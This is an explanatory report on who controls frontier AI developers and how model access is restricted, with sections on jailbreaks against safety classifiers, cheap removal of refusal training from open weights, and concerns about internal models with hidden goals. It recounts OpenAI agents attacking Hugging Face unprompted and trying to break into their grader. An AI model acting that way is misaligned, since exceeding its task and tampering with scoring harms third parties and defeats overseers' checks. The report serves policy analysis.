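The trust's share has no expiry date, but people other than the trustees can change the trust's powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the original design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. This was a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their power. The required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful and the need for a firm commitment grew.

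*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company knew how large a majority of shareholders was needed to remove the trust. If the threshold was low, a few big investors could remove the trust whenever it became inconvenient, and the trustees would know this before they chose any director. The post also noted that shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough could sue to enforce the trust agreement, but members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, could not.

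loops found that under the September 2026 version of Anthropic's charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other share classes. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

The share offering changed who could put pressure on the trust. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, but their shares carry no general vote. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If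 so, the old objection still applies, but the concern is now insiders rather than Amazon or Google.

If Anthropic's staff, rather than a cloud company, judged a dispute between the trust and the founders, that could be better or worse for safety. The staff are more likely to care about the mission, but they work for the founders, and many of them own a lot of stock.

### Who could stop a release?

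Suppose that a new model would earn billions of dollars and the developer's own safety team thinks it is too dangerous to release.

At Anthropic, Dario Amodei could delay it, and public shareholders could do almost nothing about it. Anthropic warns them in the filing that their votes generally cannot change the outcome. If Amodei wanted to go ahead, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, order a delay and dismiss him if he refused. The trustees could not give that order themselves, but they can replace their directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Before the offering, the charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trust's directors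 time to act.

The founders could not quickly undo the directors' decision. They can use their share to elect and remove three directors but not the trust's four, so they would have to win over the employees and overrule the trust. But the trust's four directors could also reverse a delay that Amodei wanted. The structure does not guarantee that they would be more cautious than he is, and directors who have run large companies might not be.

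At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or the company's board could delay the model. As an additional safeguard, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release even if the model passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Microsoft and the other investors could not overturn a delay, because they do not choose the directors. The Foundation's board could, because it appoints both the committee and the company's directors. When this structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which made the Foundation a less independent check on the company.

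At Alphabet, the decision to delay would rest with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his superior, Sundar Pichai. The board could overrule both, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could replace the board. A delay would be legal even though Alphabet is an ordinary company, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith, and Alphabet would have a business reason to avoid a disaster that would cost it a great deal. A careful executive is therefore about as free to wait at Alphabet as at Anthropic or OpenAI. Unlike those two companies, however, Alphabet has no independent body that could stop careless leaders.

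### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to try being controlled by a board that owed its duty to a mission, not to investors. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, and capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed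 him left the board.

This is weaker evidence than many people thought that money will always defeat a mission-driven board. The directors gave almost no explanation for dismissing Altman at the time, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. WilmerHale, the law firm hired by the new board to review the events, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even by her account, the directors did not try to stop a particular dangerous model, and nobody knows whether the staff would have revolted if they had.

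The crisis shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff can leave together and another company will hire them. A board can reduce this risk by explaining its decision and by acting before a leader becomes indispensable.

### What the attorneys general changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

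The two offices let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The head of the safety committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

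These conditions are stricter than the ordinary rules for a benefit corporation, which let directors weigh safety against profit, and an attorney general can enforce them. But an attorney general's office has few people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and the conditions' effect depends heavily on what the directors classify as a safety issue. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns, which were the only part of OpenAI's structure that directly limited profit. The Foundation received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

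Musk challenged the change in court. He had helped found OpenAI and had given it tens of millions of dollars, and he argued that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose. Part of his case depended on the meaning of AGI, because Microsoft's original licence did not cover it. Fletcher and Khan note his claim that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. He sought $150 billion, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

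The verdict went against Musk but did not endorse OpenAI's new structure. His motives were also open to question, since he owned a competitor. So far the attorneys general have changed OpenAI's structure far more than the lawsuit has, by negotiating before the restructuring took place.

### Does structure restrain profit?

Companies with unusual structures have given up some revenue. Anthropic writes in its filing that it chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at cybersecurity. It warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

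It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the structure. The founders might have made the same choices in an ordinary company they controlled, and skipping image generation may have been just a good way to focus on selling coding tools. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra themselves, so the decision did not test whether the Foundation's committee could stop a chief executive who wanted to proceed. Anthropic's trust had also existed for over two years when the company dropped its promise about safeguards in February 2026.

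Removing the profit motive would not end the race. In the 2013 race model, a team cuts safety because it minds losing, whatever the reason. Directors who care only about humanity may mind losing even more than investors do if they believe their rivals are reckless. Anthropic's filing fits this pattern. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research.

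Who owns and controls a developer can still matter in a narrower set of cases, such as when its leaders disagree or when a cautious chief executive faces impatient investors. The scattered shareholders of an ordinary company might replace such an executive after a bad year, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot.

### Do staff, investors and suppliers hold the real power?

The events of November 2023 are the best evidence that formal control matters less than it appears to. Altman's supporters got him reinstated as OpenAI's CEO without a majority on the board. Many employees had a lot of money at stake in his return, because the company was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion.

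Suppliers have similar power. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering, all of it without general voting rights. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, including a say in when financing becomes available and what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026. Zinner adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

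The power to leave or to withhold money is hard to use on specific decisions. Staff can wreck a company by walking out, but they cannot easily use that threat to settle whether a model needs another month of testing. The threat also works best when staff agree, as they did about Altman, and they are less likely to agree about a technical risk. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and have since diverged from it over safety. Their departure did not slow OpenAI down, and it gave the industry another competitor.

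Formal rights matter more when nobody is ready to resign over a decision and a vote settles it. They also affect what informal power can achieve. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 but could not elect a director, so the dispute ended in a negotiation over who would sit on the new board, and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat.

### Founders without shareholders

Anthropic gave its founders extra votes to help insulate them from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Shareholders can be impatient, but they are also a check on the people in charge. At Meta's annual meetings, shareholder activists spent years asking for more caution on children's safety, but Zuckerberg, whose votes decide the outcome, resisted them. Reuters reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to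 pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

On average, founder control does not seem to hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may partly be because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control. The figures also measure only returns, not harm to other people.

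Anthropic's founders are less free than Zuckerberg or Musk. They have to agree among themselves, and they have promised to give away most of their wealth, although the pledge also gives them a reason to want their shares to be worth more. Most importantly, directors they did not choose can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, while no board can safely dismiss Zuckerberg. But the trustees who pick those directors also pick their own successors, so neither the founders nor the trustees answer to voters, customers or anyone else outside the company. The directors' power to dismiss Amodei also depends on whether Anthropic's staff would stay if he were dismissed.

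## How does sharing or withholding the strongest models change the risks?

The people who control a frontier developer also decide who may use its models. The table compares the four main forms of access, from the most closed to the most open.

| Form of access | Who could misuse the model | Who can defend with it | Who can inspect it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff and anyone who steals the weights | The developer | Staff and evaluators they invite | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |
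| Selected organisations | Insiders at the developer or its partners, and intruders | The chosen organisations | Staff, invited evaluators and partners, who can test its answers | Yes, by closing accounts |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone who gets past the filters | Everyone, though the filters block some defensive work | Anyone can test its answers | Yes, but not models that others have trained on its answers |
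| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone, including its internal workings | No |

### How restricted release began

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company made this decision because the model had, in a few weeks, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human direction.

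Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws, so Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with its model. Its launch partners were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It was also talking to US officials about the model at the time.

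Most of the named Glasswing partners were American. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers met to discuss Mythos while no European government had access to it. In Britain, according to Reuters, very few banks got access, and those were mainly the local arms of American lenders. Banks without access still benefited when Glasswing partners repaired widely used software, but they could not use the model to check their own code.

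The US government soon had a large influence on who got access. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies that spring, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials objected because of security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks were continuing.

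On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and its partners, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations that met its security requirements and whose software, if successfully attacked, could lead to catastrophe. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked.

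The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the model helped defenders find flaws, but weaker evidence of how much safer anyone became, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, while about 200 organisations had access.

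Although access to Mythos Preview was restricted, Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using it since its release, but not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 lagged only briefly on cybersecurity tasks, which suggests that the early end of this range was realistic. A head start of that length is more useful for widely used software with an active maintenance team than for a water plant control system that nobody has updated in ten years.

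### One model under two names

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards.

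The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. It set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests too, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. As a result, a biology student got the weaker model for some ordinary questions.

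Users can sometimes trick classifiers with unusual prompts, which is called jailbreaking. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers in a public bounty programme found none for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks complete protection is probably impossible, so it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch. It keeps customers' requests for 30 days to help catch them.

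Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October. Access for biologists began more narrowly. R&D World described the programme for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as invitation-only, limited to selected American organisations and developed with the US government.

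The safeguards seem to hinder most scientists only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a cybersecurity test reported on the same page, Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. That is below the 76.3% scored by Mythos 5.2 but above the 61.7% scored by the previous Mythos model. Anthropic's ordinary products have gained this hacking skill within months, so the company now also has to vet people who want those products without the usual safeguards.

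Google restricted access for a much shorter time. On 28 October it opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to a small group of cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Carbon scored 59 on a widely used index of general ability, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 57. On 10 November Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

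Thirteen days is long enough to find many flaws but too short to install repairs worldwide. Anthropic's first partners had nine weeks. Google opened Carbon the day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which may be a coincidence. But a developer that keeps its best model from most customers risks losing them to a competitor that sells its own, so a long head start is hard to sustain without an agreement or rule that covers every developer.

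### Can a developer take a model back?

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a US government export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some American organisations regained access to Mythos after the government approved them on 26 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

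A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it is doubtful whether withdrawing Fable 5 made anyone safer. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

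Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so other people could repeat the test. If the conclusion is right, the order took little away from attackers, who could switch to another model. Withdrawal would protect people better if the model were far ahead of other available models. The government may also have had concerns it did not share. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details.

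The order did deprive defenders of a tool. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Switching off a hosted model can protect the public if the model proves dangerous, but it can also leave a hospital or a bank without its security tools overnight.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale could prevent another shutdown over a minor weakness, though the companies that drafted it would also benefit from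 a lenient one.

### The gap between internal and public models

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and that almost nobody was governing this use at the time. They worry most about two outcomes. A company might use a system with hidden harmful goals to develop its next models, and the system could pass those goals on or weaken the checks on its successors. Or a company might gain enormous power from its internal systems before anyone outside noticed.

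Once a model is public, thousands of outsiders try to break it, and some publish what they find. While a company withholds a model, only its staff and a few evaluators it chooses can look for problems. METR, for example, could study Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic then decided what to redact. A withheld model's mistakes can still affect people outside the company. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

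A wide gap between a company's internal and public models also misleads outsiders. Governments, competitors and the public judge AI mainly by the models they can use. If a company's internal model is a year ahead, they may think they have a year to prepare for abilities that already exist. Meanwhile the company can use the model to speed up its research, find flaws in other people's software or work out which businesses to enter. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition limits this advantage, because a developer with rivals has to sell its best systems to keep up. Rivals are also among the few outsiders with the expertise to recognise and expose wrongdoing.

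Developers could narrow the gap by telling outsiders more about their internal models. Releasing models sooner would also narrow it, but would expose the public to systems that nobody has finished testing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required some of this disclosure since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

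This gives officials information they did not have when Apollo Research published its report. But the developers carry out the assessments themselves, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, so a company could still have a system far better than anything on sale without the public knowing it exists.

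### Distillation as involuntary sharing

Selling access to a model can also help competitors to copy it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes involuntary sharing when somebody does it to another company's model without permission.

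A stronger model's skills can sometimes be copied cheaply. In an early example, *Alpaca*, Taori and colleagues (2023) paid less than $500 to have one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 instructions and answers, then spent less than $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on them. Meta's model had been poor at following instructions, but after this training it followed them about as well as OpenAI's in a small comparison. An agent's ability to work for days on a large program is harder to copy than instruction-following, because the copier needs long records of how the agent worked and not just its final answers.

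Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. The copied model learns abilities from Claude's answers but lacks the classifiers, which remain on Anthropic's servers. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone may be able to use something close to the original without its main safeguards. Fable's classifiers therefore also check for distillation and send suspicious requests to a weaker model.

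This will slow copiers more than it stops them, since they can spread their requests over many accounts and make them look like ordinary work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to resist distillation, whether or not it is harmful, because cheap copies take its customers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the fast followers' progress comes from distillation.

Distillation gives developers another reason to keep their best models internal, because others need access to a model's outputs to copy it this way. A government that wanted to protect a national lead might welcome that secrecy. Keeping the models internal would also widen the gap between the models developers have and those everyone else can see.

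### The case for open weights

The shutdown in June illustrates the strongest argument for open weights. Foreign customers lost access to Fable because of an order from a government they had no vote in, and they could not appeal. Grogan argues that a government that holds a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, whatever happens to the supplier's policies or finances. A hospital or newspaper that holds the weights can do the same.

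Grogan overstates how much independence open models bring. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes of memory, more than eight Nvidia H100 chips can hold. Its users still need expensive hardware from the same few suppliers, or a cloud company that has it. Grogan notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China. An organisation that leaves American suppliers may therefore depend on Chinese companies for its next model, although nobody can take away the one it has.

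Open weights also increase competition, because any cloud company can host an open model and undercut the others. They help researchers even more, who can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it to test a theory, and repeat an experiment years later. A closed developer may change or retire a model in the middle of a study. Most of what outsiders learn about how these systems work depends on access to the weights. Few developers also publish their training data, so researchers usually cannot examine it.

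### The case against open weights

Someone who downloads a model does not have to run the developer's classifiers. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and more training can remove these. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities.

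Developers may be able to build a more durable safeguard by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons before training a set of small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use such knowledge when someone supplied it in a prompt. The method is also unlikely to work for hacking, because a model needs to understand how programs fail to write good ones.

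Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. If researchers discover a year later that the model can help design a virus, every copy will still work. A developer that restricts access at first can still publish the weights later, which is a good reason to wait when people are unsure how dangerous a model is.

Supporters of openness reply that waiting achieves little if the same ability is available elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the extra harm people could do with an open model compared with closed models or a search engine. They found that most existing studies had not done this. The standard is fair for judging a single release, but if every developer compares its new model with last month's best open one, each release can look harmless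 while the total risk keeps growing.

### What attackers are using

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

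This is the best available evidence that open models are already helping criminals, but it is much weaker evidence that banning open models would stop the attacks, because some attackers were buying access to models on the black market instead. A ban would also have to cover Chinese developers, and it could not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The agency's reassurance about good practice applies only to the kinds of attack it has seen. Installing updates promptly protects an organisation against flaws that already have a fix, but not against flaws that only the attacker knows about. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in its first few weeks. Once open models can do the same, an organisation that does everything right could still be vulnerable, unless defenders have found and fixed most of the flaws first.

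Waiting to publish weights therefore helps most where defenders can use the time. With six months of access to a restricted model, they can make widely used software permanently harder to attack. Delay helps less in biology, because defenders cannot repair the human body as they can repair a program, and a vaccine for one virus may do nothing against the next. After a delay, a model's hacking skills could be fairly safe to publish while its knowledge of viruses is still almost as dangerous as before.

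## May competing developers agree to slow down?

If the leading developers all held back their best models together, none would lose customers to the others. There are so few leading developers that four chief executives could settle the terms in one meeting.

When a few firms agree to offer customers less than they would under competition, the law treats them as a cartel. Such agreements do the most harm when the firms control most of the market, because customers then have few alternatives. AI developers might also profit from slowing down. Suppose that four of them each spend $1 billion on training a new model every six months. If they agreed to train only one each per year, each would save $1 billion annually, and their customers would have no better model to switch to. Developers could sign the same agreement whether they feared an accident or only wanted to cut costs.

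### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they use two main tests. Under the per se rule, a court presumes that the agreement is harmful and does not consider the companies' reasons for it. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

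Felstead explains that courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and the rule of reason to most others. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would probably face the per se rule, even if they spent all the extra money on safety research.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A developer that pauses alone does not violate it, and neither do rivals that see the pause and independently decide to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because their similar behaviour was not enough to suggest an agreement.

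Developers that do make an agreement will struggle to defend it on the ground that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this defence in the 1970s. Its code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work, making buildings and bridges unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Congress had already chosen competition as national policy, so the society could not use the rule of reason to argue that competition was bad for its profession.

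The usual case for a joint AI slowdown resembles the argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because both depend on the claim that competition makes firms careless. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops courts from ever weighing benefits such as safety against a loss of competition.

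Developers could defend an agreement more easily if they showed that it improved the product for buyers. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court accepted that some products cannot exist unless competitors agree on rules, such as the size of the field. The Court therefore applied the rule of reason to the colleges' joint television plan, but it still found the plan illegal. AI developers could argue that nobody will trust AI agents without common security tests. That argument is harder to make for a slowdown, since companies already sell agents without a slowdown. It also leaves out the people safety researchers worry about most, such as those at a hospital attacked with somebody else's AI model, because they are not the model's buyers.

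### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that project and assist it instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

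Felstead points out that the two halves of this promise have different legal consequences. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, and section 1 would not apply. But it could hardly assist another developer without that developer's consent, and the result might be an agreement between competitors that one will leave the market. Its legality would depend on the details, and the charter gives very few. It does not explain how to tell whether a project shares OpenAI's values or is close to AGI.

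OpenAI could therefore safely keep its promise to stop competing, but keeping its promise to assist the other project might do more for safety. A project about to build AGI could benefit more from OpenAI's researchers and chips than from having one less competitor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A joint slowdown seemed much more urgent after July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dario Amodei describes the attack in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Nobody had asked for the attack, and it had nothing to do with the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to break into the "grader", the system scoring their work.

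The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not explain how he reached these figures, and they are much less certain than the incident itself. But the incident is strong evidence that AI agents can work together on something harmful that nobody wanted. Amodei adds that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

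His other reason for concern is that AI research feedback has, he writes, made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposes pacing frontier AI development without halting training or technical progress. His first step is for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work among bank staff in a similar way.

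In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compares this to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

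Only the second of the three steps requires competitors to agree with one another, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, which section 1 allows. The third step also avoids the problem because treaties between governments are not private agreements.

### Buist v. Anthropic

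*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

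On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they are AI users from Florida and California who want to represent a larger class of customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that this makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

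The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They allege that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

Public statements give the plaintiffs an advantage over the telephone customers in *Twombly*, who had to infer an agreement from the phone companies' behaviour. The plaintiffs also do not allege, or need to prove, that the AI developers' fears are fake. The engineers' society would have lost its case in 1978 even if it was sincere.

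The statements are less clear about what the companies agreed to do. Companies that work together for several weeks might be comparing test methods rather than promising to delay their models. When Altman said OpenAI would not wait, he could have meant that it would act alone. A court would have to decide whether these statements plausibly describe a commitment between the companies.

The plaintiffs will also find it difficult to show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November, so customers did not have to wait long for improvements. The releases might have come sooner without an agreement, but nobody can observe that alternative. The plaintiffs could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved ten days after they sued. But OpenAI said the model had failed the company's safety standards, and a company may cancel its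 own product for almost any reason.

### The administration's response

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is a lasting barrier against competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of seeking protection from competition.

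Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits themselves. The two requests are compatible, however. A company that wants a slowdown might prefer a law but accept a private agreement until Congress passes one.

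### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific agreement, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

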